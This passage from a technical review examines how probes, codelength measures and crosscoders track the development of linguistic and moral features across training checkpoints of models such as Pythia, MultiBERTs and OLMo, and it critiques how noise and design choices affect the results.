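Voita and Titov also tested a version that sends the labels in growing blocks and, after each block, trains a new probe on everything sent so far. The total code length is low if the probe learns the task from few examples. The two versions led to the same conclusions.

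They tested the method on activations from ELMo, a language model built from LSTM layers, using about 950,000 training tokens, each labelled with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they made a control task by giving each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe can solve the task only by memorising words.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
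|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

Sending the tags without any model would take about 5,100 kilobits. In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the real tags still had the shorter code.

### Nine tasks in MultiBERTs

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues applied this method to 58 checkpoints from each of five MultiBERTs runs, 290 models in all. Scores on many tasks were already nearly final at step 20,000, the first official checkpoint after the start, so they repeated the early part of training themselves, which produced half of the checkpoints. They trained a probe for each of nine tasks on every model, for a total of 2,610 probes.

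They scored the probes by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 (0.05% and 0.5% of the two million steps).

| Task | When the probe's score levels off | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, topic | within 10,000 steps | 0.5% |
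| Semantic tags | about the same, with more variation | 0.5% |
| Syntactic dependencies, coreference | about 100,000 steps | 5% |
| Named entities | still rising after 100,000 steps | over 5% |
| Sentiment, inference between sentences | small second rise after 100,000 steps | over 5% |
| Question answering | mostly near chance | – |

Topic and semantic tags levelled off before syntactic dependencies did, so the table doesn't divide neatly into early syntax and late semantics. The classes within each task show a clearer pattern: most parts of speech stopped improving by step 10,000, but nouns continued. Among named entities, times and numbers settled early, while people and organisations kept improving. Language has few pronouns and determiners but an open-ended set of names, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that the model represents names better as it encounters more of them. A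 single settling time for a task therefore averages over classes that settle at very different times.

Codelength, measured relative to the untrained model, kept falling after the scores levelled off, even for part of speech. The untrained baseline is necessary because probes scored above 60% on part of speech and coreference at step 0, probably by memorising each word's random embedding.

The subspaces also kept rotating. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the angle from one checkpoint to the next was about 45°. By the end of training it had fallen to between 5° and 20°. The slowdown per step is even larger, because the early checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and the late ones 100,000. If the nine early rotations of 45° were in independent directions, the subspace at step 10,000 would be nearly orthogonal (about 87°) to the one at step 1,000, and a probe trained during the steepest phase of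 learning would soon stop working.

Two other results from the same probes suggest that the later movement is at least partly real. The layers with the highest probe weights kept changing until about step 500,000, a quarter of the way through training. They moved lower for topic and higher for sentiment and inference. The subspaces of different tasks overlapped most between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and less afterwards. Random error in the probes would produce such a trend only if the error grew.

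Subspaces from different seeds were more than 80° apart at every checkpoint, but the depth at which the information for each task was easiest to read varied little between seeds. Training therefore places each property at roughly the same depth across seeds, in directions that depend on the starting weights.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also fine-tuned entire models from five checkpoints. Starting from step 20,000 gave 90% to 95% of the best performance on most tasks, while starting from step 5,000 did not. For part of speech, starting from the untrained model was enough. For dependencies, results improved up to the last checkpoint, so pre-training kept helping long after the probe's score had levelled off.

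### Seven tasks in PolyPythias

Van der Wal and colleagues repeated the analysis on all five sizes of PolyPythias, using seven of the nine tasks and leaving out inference and question answering. Scores and codelength began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000 (7% of training). In the smallest models, some scores changed later.

The angle between successive checkpoints rose until step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000, and then fell to about 20° by the end. Part of the initial rise may come from the doubling interval between early checkpoints. The curves had almost the same shape at every model size, with an average correlation of 0.94 for the angles and 0.99 for the scores. But on semantic tasks, final codelength as a percentage of the untrained model's was 5 to 10 percentage points lower for models above 100 million parameters than for smaller ones.

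Van der Wal and colleagues remark that the phases occur at the same time as in MultiBERTs. The timing matches in training steps, but not in the share of the run completed or the amount of text processed. Step 10,000 is 7% of the way through Pythia's run, after about 21 billion tokens, and 0.5% of the way through the MultiBERTs run, after at most 1.3 billion. If the match is more than a coincidence, the number of weight updates may matter more for these tasks than the amount of text.

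The models' answers to multiple-choice questions settled later than the probe scores. Their agreement with the final checkpoint's answers, corrected for chance, was about 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and rose until the end of training. Something that affects these answers was therefore still changing after the probe scores for the seven kinds of information had roughly levelled off.

### Movement or probe noise

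It is unclear how much of the final 20° is movement. A probe only estimates the best directions, and its errors contribute to the angle. Suppose a task has one true direction that doesn't change between two checkpoints, and each probe misses it by an angle φ. In a space of many dimensions, the two errors are almost perpendicular, so the cosine between the probes is about cos²φ. An error of 14° in each probe would therefore produce an angle of about 20°.

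The control is to train two probes on the same checkpoint. Any angle between them is noise, and it gives a correction:

cos(movement) ≈ cos(angle between checkpoints) / cos(angle between two probes on one checkpoint)

If two probes on the same checkpoint differ by 15°, an observed angle of 20° between checkpoints implies a movement of about 13°. If they differ by 20°, the observed angle is not evidence of movement.

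The two probes used to estimate noise should differ in the same ways as the probes being compared. Probes for two checkpoints are usually trained on the same sentences, so they share some errors, which cancel. In that case, the right control is to retrain on the same sentences with a new random seed. Using different sentences would overestimate the noise.

In published results, noise can be negligible or larger than 20°, depending on the probe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares directions in Olmo models after three stages of post-training, the further training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) retrains probes for moral concepts on resampled sentences, using a single checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B.

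| Comparison | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Three post-training stages, Olmo 7B and 32B | at least 0.998 | at most 4° |
| Pre-trained and post-trained Olmo 32B | 0.83 | 34° |
| Pre-trained and post-trained Olmo 7B | 0.72 | 44° |
| One checkpoint, resampled sentences, layers 6–15 | mostly above 0.80 | mostly below 37° |
| One checkpoint, resampled sentences, layers 0–5 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 37° to 42° |
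| One checkpoint, probe weights and difference of means | 0.67 to 0.72 | 44° to 48° |

Reblitz-Richardson's probes had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences each, so large errors are unsurprising. Van der Wal and colleagues had far more data, for example about 116,000 training sentences for the part-of-speech task. Their results are probably much less noisy for that task, but may be noisier for semantic tags, which have 7,745 sentences and 69 classes.

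The last row of the table concerns a different problem, which is that two methods can find different directions for the same concept in the same model. Subtracting the average activation of neutral sentences from that of moral ones gave a direction more than 40° from the probe's. A probe's weights depend on whatever else varies in the activations, because the probe has to avoid directions that would confuse the classes. The weights can therefore change direction when an unrelated feature grows, even if the difference between the classes stays the same.

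Comparing subspaces from more distant existing checkpoints could help separate real movement from noise, without additional probes. Movement usually accumulates, while noise doesn't depend on how far apart the checkpoints are. In MultiBERTs, steps 1,000,000 and 2,000,000 are ten checkpoint intervals apart. If each turn of 5° to 20° were real and in an independent direction, the subspaces at those two steps would be 16° to 58° apart. If the turns were all noise, the subspaces would be only 5° to 20° apart. Until someone reports such a comparison, 20° is best read as an upper limit on the typical late movement between successive Pythia checkpoints.

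### Whether the loss still depends on the subspace

Wang and colleagues asked whether the training loss remains sensitive to a subspace after probes can decode information from it. They trained probes for 12 properties, including parts of speech, named entities and word frequencies, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They then computed the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activations, which points in the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest.

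Their measure, Concept Energy, takes four steps:

1. Find the share of the squared gradient that lies in the probe's subspace.
2. Divide it by *k*/*d*, the share that a random subspace of *k* out of *d* dimensions would hold on average.
3. Take the logarithm to base 2.
4. Subtract the same quantity for a probe trained on a control task with random labels.

The part-of-speech subspace in Pythia-410M has 15 of 1,024 dimensions, so a random subspace of that size would hold 1.5% of the squared gradient. A share of 5.9% is four times as much and gives a value of 2 before the subtraction.

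Concept Energy reached its first peak before the steepest rise in the probe's advantage over its control for 11 of the 12 properties in Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B. But when Wang and colleagues used the point at which half of the total energy had accumulated instead of the first peak, energy came first for only four properties in each model.

The later shifts matter more for dating the end of change. In about 45% of the combinations of layer and property, Concept Energy had more than one peak. In the third layer of Pythia-1B, Concept Energy for word frequency fell and then rose again, ending high, while for parts of speech it peaked once and then stayed lower. Probe scores usually just rose and levelled off.

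A high value late in training doesn't mean the model is still learning the property. If the model uses a finished plural feature to choose between "is" and "are", changing the activation along that feature will still change the loss. Because the measure is a share, it can also rise when gradients elsewhere shrink. Wang and colleagues caution that the measure does not show that the model uses a concept. High energy together with a subspace that keeps turning by more than the probe noise would be stronger evidence of continued learning than either alone.

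### Moral concepts in OLMo 2

Reblitz-Richardson studied six categories from moral foundations theory, which divides moral judgement into psychological concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. For each category, a probe separated moral sentences from matched neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson then calculated the average cosine between the six probes' directions at each of 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, from step 0 to step 36,000.

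| Step | Share of the first training stage | Average cosine between the six directions | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.3% | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 1.9% | 0.29 | 96–98% |

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the directions reach their mutual arrangement by about step 2,000, while accuracy improves until about step 25,000. Accuracy was already 97% at step 5,000, so the gains over the next 20,000 steps were very small. The arrangement wasn't completely fixed after step 2,000, since the average cosine rose a little further and then declined to about 0.26 in the fully trained model.

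Probe noise also affects this result. Errors in the six probes lower the cosines between their directions, so some of the early rise may come from the probes becoming more accurate. In an earlier version of the analysis, Reblitz-Richardson had not fixed the probes' random seed, and the average cosine jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38 across checkpoints. That range is twice the size of the later decline from 0.34 to 0.29. Fixing the seed removed the jumps.

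Even if the average were exactly constant, all six directions could have turned together. Comparing each direction with the same direction at the next checkpoint would show whether they did.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* covers the same checkpoints and shows how much a property's date also depends on the test sentences. It dates each property to the first checkpoint where average accuracy reaches 70%.

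| What distinguishes the sentences in a pair | Step at 70% accuracy | Accuracy from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" or "greeted" | 1,000 | 86% |
| One positive or negative adjective | 2,000 | 80% |
| A mild word that changes the moral meaning in context | 5,000 | 63% |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical wording | 6,000 | 59% |

Sets of sentences that are easier to sort by their words have earlier dates. In the third set, a sentence might describe lying to protect someone or lying to humiliate them. To check that the probe wasn't just memorising words like "protect" and "humiliate", the study trained it on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of these words. Accuracy on the fourth type levelled off near 82% by about step 9,000, or 0.5% of the first training stage, so the model combines the words with their context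 at that point.

### Fragility after accuracy levels off

Probe accuracy on the pairs with a morally loaded word was about 94% by step 4,000 and hardly changed afterwards. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* proposes a measure that does not reach a ceiling so soon:

1. Train a probe on the ordinary activations of a layer.
2. Add random noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the test activations.
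3. Raise σ through the values 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100.
4. Record the first σ at which accuracy drops below 60%, called the critical noise.

A low critical noise means that the representation is fragile. For a linear probe, only noise along the probe's direction affects the result. If every test sentence lies on the correct side of the class boundary, at a distance *m* from it, the share that stays correct is Φ(*m*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share falls to 60% when σ is about 4*m*. Critical noise therefore measures the sentences' distance from the boundary, which can keep changing while accuracy stays constant.

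Critical noise, averaged over layers, was 18.3 at step 4,000 and 18.4 at step 10,000, then fell to 4.7 by step 36,000. On this evidence, the representation became more fragile while accuracy stayed the same.

However, the distance *m* also depends on the size of the activations. Halving every activation halves both *m* and the critical noise without making the classes harder to tell apart. When the study rescaled each layer's activations to the same typical size at every checkpoint, critical noise rose only from 13.8 to 15.0 over the same period, so most of the apparent change was in the scale of the activations.

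Rescaling also removed most of the difference between layers. Late layers had tolerated 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones for much of the run, and after rescaling the ratio was about 2. For the sentences that depend on context, rescaled critical noise rose from 4.1 to 5.9. The study treats this as flat, but the test is too coarse to confirm that, because each value of σ is about three times the one before. A single layer moving up one step, from 10 to 30, would raise the average over 16 layers by 1.25.

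Fragility is more informative when the activations have a similar scale. The study also fine-tuned three copies of OLMo 2 1B from step 1,000, one on moral stories, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on non-moral text. Final probe accuracy was 74% or 75% for all three. The copy trained on repeated statements was the most fragile. Rescaling shrank the difference by about two-thirds, but that copy was still the most fragile.

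### Opposite trends in two larger models

The OLMo 2 studies end at 1.9% of the first training stage. *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad, 2026) follows two larger models for longer, using seven checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and eleven of Apertus 8B, an open model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, it compares the activations for exam questions in five knowledge-oriented subjects, such as anatomy, with those in five reasoning-oriented subjects, such as formal logic. It measures separation as the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the sum of the within-group variances.

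Accuracy on the questions rose in both models, but separation in the residual stream fell from 0.28 to 0.16 in Olmo 3 and rose from 0.25 to 0.32 in Apertus, with reversals along the way in both. The study's description of the two runs as having no common direction refers to these opposite trends, not to vectors in activation space. Linear probe scores changed much less, rising from 0.81 to 0.85 in Olmo 3 and from 0.79 to 0.80 in Apertus.

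A probe's score can therefore stay steady while the two groups move closer together or further apart relative to their spread. The trends may also have little to do with knowledge or reasoning. In five finished models, probes on the activations did not distinguish the two kinds of question significantly better than classifiers that used only the text of the prompts. The opposite trends in Olmo 3 and Apertus could come from the data, the training stages or chance. There is one run of each model, and only the Olmo 3 checkpoints continue past pre-training, into mid-training and long-document stages.

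## Individual features followed with one dictionary shared by all checkpoints

A probe can follow only a property that a researcher has already thought of and labelled. Dictionary methods find thousands of candidate features at a time from the activations alone. If several checkpoints share one dictionary, each feature keeps the same index throughout training, so a researcher can see when it appears, changes direction in activation space, or fades.

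### Sparse autoencoders

A layer with 2,048 dimensions probably represents far more than 2,048 features. According to the superposition hypothesis, models manage this by giving features directions that are not quite perpendicular, which works because any one token has only a few of the features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It has many more dictionary entries than the layer has dimensions, and it processes each activation *x* in two stages:

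*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*′

The encoder *E* turns the activation into a code *f*, with one value for each entry. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, which leaves most entries inactive. The decoder *D* then adds up the decoder directions of the active entries, each multiplied by its value in the code. For "students", the sum might contain 3 times a direction for plural nouns and 2 times a direction for people. The vectors *b* and *b*′ are learned offsets. Training minimises

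loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

where *d*ᵢ is the decoder direction of entry *i*. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, puts a price on every active entry, and λ sets the price.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the order of a dictionary's entries is arbitrary. An SAE also does not find a unique set of features. As a result, entry 500 of a dictionary trained on one checkpoint does not correspond to entry 500 of a dictionary trained on the next.

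### One code for every checkpoint

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder to compare layers, and also to compare finished models. It works in the same way for checkpoints. Let *x*ₜ be a token's activation at checkpoint *t*. Each checkpoint has its own encoder *E*ₜ and decoder *D*ₜ, but there is only one code:

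*f* = ReLU(Σₜ *E*ₜ*x*ₜ + *b*)

*x̂*ₜ = *D*ₜ*f* + *b*ₜ

loss = Σₜ ‖*x*ₜ − *x̂*ₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢₜ‖

The crosscoder's encoders add up evidence from all checkpoints, and every decoder uses the sum. Each dictionary entry has a single value for "students" but a separate decoder direction *d*ᵢₜ at each checkpoint. Lindsey and colleagues count a feature as the same in two places if it is active on the same text, even if its direction differs. A crosscoder therefore keeps a feature's meaning fixed while allowing its direction and strength to change between checkpoints.

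### Decoder norm as a measure of strength

The length of *d*ᵢₜ, called the decoder norm, indicates how strong the feature is at checkpoint *t*. Suppose an entry has the value 1 on every plural noun, and the model's plural feature adds a vector of length *s* to the activations of those tokens. If the decoder points the right way and has norm *n*, the reconstruction error is (*s* − *n*)² and the penalty is λ*n*. Their sum is smallest at

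*n* = *s* − λ/2, or 0 if *s* is below λ/2

At a checkpoint without the feature, *s* is 0, so any positive norm would add both error and penalty. Where the feature exists, the norm rises with its strength. With λ = 0.4, strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.15 give norms of 0.8, 0.3 and 0. A weakness of the method is that a faint feature can get the same norm of 0 as an absent one.

This works because the penalty adds up an entry's norms at the separate checkpoints. Lindsey and colleagues also considered using the square root of the sum of the squared norms. Suppose an entry has a norm of 1 at one checkpoint and 0 at another. Raising the second norm to 0.1 increases the sum by 0.1 but increases the square root by only 0.005, so the square-root penalty would put hardly any pressure on the second norm to stay at zero.

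Norms don't show which of two features is stronger, because doubling a feature's values in the code and halving its norm at every checkpoint changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. He et al. therefore treat only the shape of a norm curve as meaningful, and researchers usually divide each curve by its maximum.

### Features in 32 checkpoints of Pythia

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used only 32 of the 154 checkpoints to limit compute. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has 98,304 dictionary entries, with an encoder and decoder for each checkpoint. It has about 4.8 billion weights, thirty times as many as the model. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder rebuilt the activations about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone.

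Unlike the penalty above, theirs applies tanh, which levels off at 1, to each entry's contribution *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢₜ‖. The penalty is 0.76 for a contribution of 1 and 0.96 for a contribution of 2, so shrinking a strong feature lowers it only slightly. For weak features, the penalty is nearly equal to the contribution. Ge and colleagues also make an entry inactive at any checkpoint where its contribution is below a learned threshold. An entry can therefore be active on "students" late in training and inactive on the same word early on.

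Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialization features were present before training. Their norms dropped and recovered around step 128, then slowly decayed. Emergent features started to form mainly around step 1,000, 0.7% of the way through training, and peaked at various later steps. Some rose abruptly and others gradually.

A feature can exist at step 0 because a dictionary entry for a single word only has to pick out that word's random embedding. Ge and colleagues cite earlier evidence of such features, including *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most entries exist at step 0.

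The two patterns also appeared in two more Pythia-160M runs with different seeds, in a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford, and when Ge and colleagues used a different text collection or 16 checkpoints instead of 32. In the GPT-2 model, however, the initialization features peaked some way into training, not at the beginning. Ge and colleagues rescale every checkpoint's activations to the same average length, and early in this model's training, large vectors for each token's position made up most of that length. As those vectors shrank relative to the rest, the word features took up a larger share. A feature's norm can therefore rise because something else in the activations has shrunk.

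### Directions before and after step 1,000

Ge and colleagues compared each emergent feature's decoder direction at every pair of checkpoints. On average, directions from before step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal to those from after it. The directions then turned slowly, and at the final checkpoint they still clearly resembled those from just after step 1,000.

They call this a turning point, but either a sharp rotation or features that did not exist yet could produce this result. The average includes emergent features, which by definition are weak or absent before step 1,000. A decoder vector of almost zero length has an essentially arbitrary direction, so it would be nearly perpendicular to any later one. Comparing only features with a substantial norm on both sides of step 1,000 would separate the two explanations.

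The slow rotation afterwards is harder to dismiss, because the features have substantial norms by then. Probe subspaces also kept rotating after the probes' scores had levelled off.

### How long features last

Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm is above 0.3. They report that most emergent features persist for more than 60% of the checkpoints, and conclude that models retain what they have learned.

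Twenty of the 32 checkpoints come before step 10,000, and the other 12 cover the remaining 93% of the run, so 60% of the checkpoints does not correspond to 60% of training.

| Range of steps | Checkpoints in the range | Share of the 32 checkpoints | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9,000 | 20 | 63% | 6% |
| 1,000 to 34,000 | 13 | 41% | 23% |
| 2,000 to 143,000 | 20 | 63% | 99% |

A lifetime of 20 checkpoints therefore tells us very little about a feature that exists from the start. A feature that forms at step 2,000 must survive to the end of the run to last that long, and one that forms at step 3,000 has too few checkpoints left to reach 60%. If "60%" means 60% of all 32 checkpoints, the claim is stronger than it sounds, because it implies that most emergent features form very early and stay.

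The wording could also mean 60% of the checkpoints that remain after a feature forms, which is a weaker requirement. A feature that forms at step 1,000 would then need to appear in only 13 checkpoints, and could disappear after step 34,000, less than a quarter of the way through training. Reporting lifetimes in steps would remove the ambiguity.

The threshold is also lenient. If it applies to norms with a maximum of 1, as in the plotted curves, a feature that has lost two-thirds of its peak strength still counts as present. A long lifetime is therefore good evidence that training has not erased a feature, but weak evidence that the feature has stopped changing.

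### Simple features before complex ones

In Pythia-6.9B, Ge and colleagues used fixed rules to find three types of feature:

- previous-token features, which respond to whatever follows a particular token;
- induction features, which respond to a token the second time it appears in a repeated pair, and so help to predict the other half of the pair;
- context-sensitive features, which are active on many tokens within a few specific contexts.

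The previous-token features arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000 (0.7% to 3.5% of the way through training). Most induction and context-sensitive features arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (7% to 70%). Ge and colleagues describe the order as previous-token, then induction, then context-sensitive. The previous-token features clearly came first, but the ranges for the other two types overlap.

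A more general test used 100 randomly chosen emergent features of Pythia-160M. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 read the ten passages on which each feature was most active and rated the feature's complexity from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The correlation between this rating and the step at which the norm peaked was 0.309 (95% confidence interval about 0.12 to 0.48, *p* = 0.002). More complex features tend to peak later, but the peak step accounts for only about 10% of the variance in the ratings.

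Some late features may be new versions of old ones. Ge and colleagues found three dictionary entries that all respond to long repeated passages and contribute to induction. Each exists for one continuous stretch of training, and the stretches don't overlap. They also searched dictionaries of different sizes for similar entries, defined as those whose decoder directions had a cosine above 0.7. After step 2,000, almost every checkpoint had exactly one active entry for this concept, but larger dictionaries split the concept among more entries over the course of training. With a large dictionary, one lasting ability can therefore show up as several features that form and disappear, with the last forming well into training.

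Ge and colleagues call this feature splitting. They consider it rare and found it mainly among features active on many tokens. They suggest that the model refines which tokens a feature responds to, until the old and new versions differ enough to need separate dictionary entries. If so, the concept has been present since step 2,000, and its exact boundary changes later.

### Which features carry subject–verb agreement

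To find the features behind a particular ability, Ge and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as "The teachers near the desk" and the same sentence with "teacher". The metric *m* is how much higher the model scores the correct verb than the wrong one. An entry's attribution is the difference in its value between the two sentences, multiplied by the effect of a small change in that value on *m*:

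attribution = (*f*ᵢ in the original − *f*ᵢ in the altered sentence) × ∂*m*/∂*f*ᵢ

Because the effect can vary along the way from one value to the other, they averaged the gradient over ten points between them.

Of the dictionary entries that mattered for these sentences, two that respond to plural nouns appeared first. Later ones respond to phrases such as "near the desk" that separate the noun from the verb, and two of these mark the end of the phrase, one more accurately than the other. Three of the phrase-related entries were each the largest contributor at different checkpoints. The model was therefore still changing how it solved the task after the first entries appeared, although some of this change could be feature splitting.

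Removing a few dozen of the highest-ranked entries in one layer of Pythia-160M disrupted agreement, and keeping only those entries restored it. Random entries had much less effect. On a harder task, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", removing the top entries also hurt performance, but keeping only those entries did not restore it.

### Two proposed phases of training

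The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few of the emergent features exist. Ge and colleagues propose that the model is learning simple word statistics during this period. On 10 million tokens, they compared the model's predictions with how often each token occurs (unigram frequencies) and how often it follows a given token (bigram frequencies). The difference from both quickly became small, and the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach from those frequencies alone. They call this period the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase.

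They also estimated how much of the activation space the features occupy. An entry's dimensionality at checkpoint *t* is

*D*ᵢ = ‖*d*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*d̂*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ)²

where *d̂*ᵢ is *d*ᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes the entry itself. Two perpendicular entries have a dimensionality of 1 each. Two identical entries share one dimension and have ½ each. The total over all entries first fell and then, around step 1,000, began to rise, eventually reaching about 70% of the 768 dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues infer that the initialization features are squeezed together to make room for new ones. The total was a smaller share of the available dimensions in Pythia-6.9B, which they attribute to its smaller dictionary, so the height of the curve depends partly on the crosscoder.

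There is good evidence that most features begin to form at the boundary between the phases, but the boundary does not show when they finish forming. Features peak throughout the feature learning phase, which lasts for the other 99% of the run.

### Relative indirect effect

A feature with a large decoder norm may not matter for a given task, so Bayazit and colleagues measured each feature's influence on the model's output instead. They used their heatmaps of middle-layer activations to choose checkpoints of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B, then trained each crosscoder on two or three of those checkpoints. Each dictionary had 16,384 entries and was trained on 400 million tokens.

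The task was again subject–verb agreement. After "The octopi", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The metric is

*m* = log *p*(wrong word) − log *p*(correct word)

and an entry's indirect effect (IE) is the change in *m* when its value is set to zero. Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.2, so *m* is −1.1. If both probabilities are 0.4 without the plural entry, *m* rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 1.1. A positive value means that the entry helps. Because testing every entry separately would take too long, Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, much as Ge and colleagues did.

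For a crosscoder with three checkpoints, the relative indirect effect (RelIE) of an entry at checkpoint *c* is

RelIE = |IE at *c*| / (|IE at *c*₁| + |IE at *c*₂| + |IE at *c*₃|)

In Pythia-1B, the entry for plural nouns that refer to people scores 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Removing it therefore has almost no effect at the first checkpoint compared with the others, and more than twice as much effect at the second as at the third. The scores are shares, so they don't show whether the effect is large at any checkpoint. They also use absolute values, so an entry that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another would have equal scores at both.

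| What the entry in Pythia-1B responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

To test the measure, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important entries for each of four kinds of agreement, one at a time, and compared the damage at two checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, the ratio of the damage at the two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with RelIE and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm. RelIE and the damage ratio measure the same thing, so their high correlation mainly confirms that the gradients estimate the effect of removal well. Decoder norms are a fair guide to when the model uses a feature,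 but between 128 million and 1 billion tokens their correlation with the damage ratio was only 0.316 for one kind of agreement.

### New features after accuracy levels off

Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement levelled off at 4 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues ranked the 100 most influential dictionary entries and found that many were shared by the checkpoints at 4 and 286 billion tokens, while many others mattered at only one. The model therefore reached about the same accuracy at both checkpoints with partly different features.

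They describe the change as a move from detectors of particular words and word endings to more abstract grammatical categories. The person who labelled an entry did not see its RelIE scores, so expectations about early and late features should have had little influence on the labels. But the trend is less uniform than this description suggests, and the evidence that influential features keep becoming more abstract is weaker than the evidence that they keep changing. Of the nine labelled entries that matter mainly at Pythia-1B's final checkpoint, two respond to line breaks and one has no clear interpretation. Of the seven entries that matter mainly at 3 trillion tokens in OLMo-1B, three respond to line breaks and two have no clear interpretation.

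In the multilingual BLOOM-1B, features of different languages merged. Early on, English had its own feature for the main verb, while punctuation features were already shared by several languages. Bayazit and colleagues listed the ten most influential features for each language and counted how many each pair of languages had in common. The overlap was clearly higher at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was about the same. It rose most among languages written in the Latin alphabet. Hindi shared mostly punctuation and bracket features with other languages.

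With only three checkpoints, such a crosscoder cannot show when a change took place. An entry that matters at 286 billion tokens but not at 4 billion could have formed at any point in the last 98.6% of the run. Ge and colleagues' 12 checkpoints after step 10,000 narrow the timing much further.

The crosscoders also miss part of what the final model uses. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia-1B's activations with reconstructions from the code shared by all three checkpoints, the loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. They therefore probably found only some of the late features.

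### Whether the shared code imposes continuity

A crosscoder could make features look more continuous than they are. Because all checkpoints share the same code, an entry cannot respond to the final "s" of "gas" early in training and to the plural "children" later. The crosscoder would have to represent such a change with two entries, one that fades and one that rises, or with a single entry that fits both periods badly. Ge and colleagues' thresholds relax this only slightly, by letting a feature be active on fewer of the same tokens when it is weaker. A long lifetime therefore cannot show that a feature kept its meaning, because the method assumes that it does.

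Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder is unlikely to join unrelated features. If one entry stood for plurals at one checkpoint and dates at another, every plural noun would wrongly add a date to the second checkpoint's reconstruction. Training would penalise this error, and the entry would respond to a confusing mixture of text. The argument is convincing for unrelated features but less so for similar ones. An entry for both "students" and "teachers" could remain useful at a checkpoint where the model still represents the two words separately.

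The clearest case is an untrained model in which an entry is active on four equally common words, each with its own random embedding of length 1. The average of the four vectors has a length of about 0.5, so the decoder can lower the reconstruction error with a norm close to 0.5, minus any reduction from the penalty. The entry then seems to exist at step 0, although the model does not yet represent anything the four words share. For 100 words, the average has a length of only about 0.1, so broad features are much less likely than narrow ones to appear too early. Separate entries for the individual words would also reduce the effect.

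A related problem has been found in crosscoders that cover several layers of one model. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained them on eight layers of Pythia-410M and other models. They divided the sum of each entry's decoder norms by the largest norm, which gives 8 if the feature is equally strong in all layers and 1 if it exists in only one. The average was above 7. They then set each layer's input to zero in turn, measured how much the entry's value changed, and combined the changes in the same way. This average was only about 2. The features appeared from their decoder norms to be spread across all eight layers, but the entries' values depended mostly on the input from one or two.

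Nobody seems to have run this test on checkpoints. If a code depended mainly on the last few checkpoints, a smooth norm curve could reflect how well late features correlate with earlier activations rather than how a feature developed.

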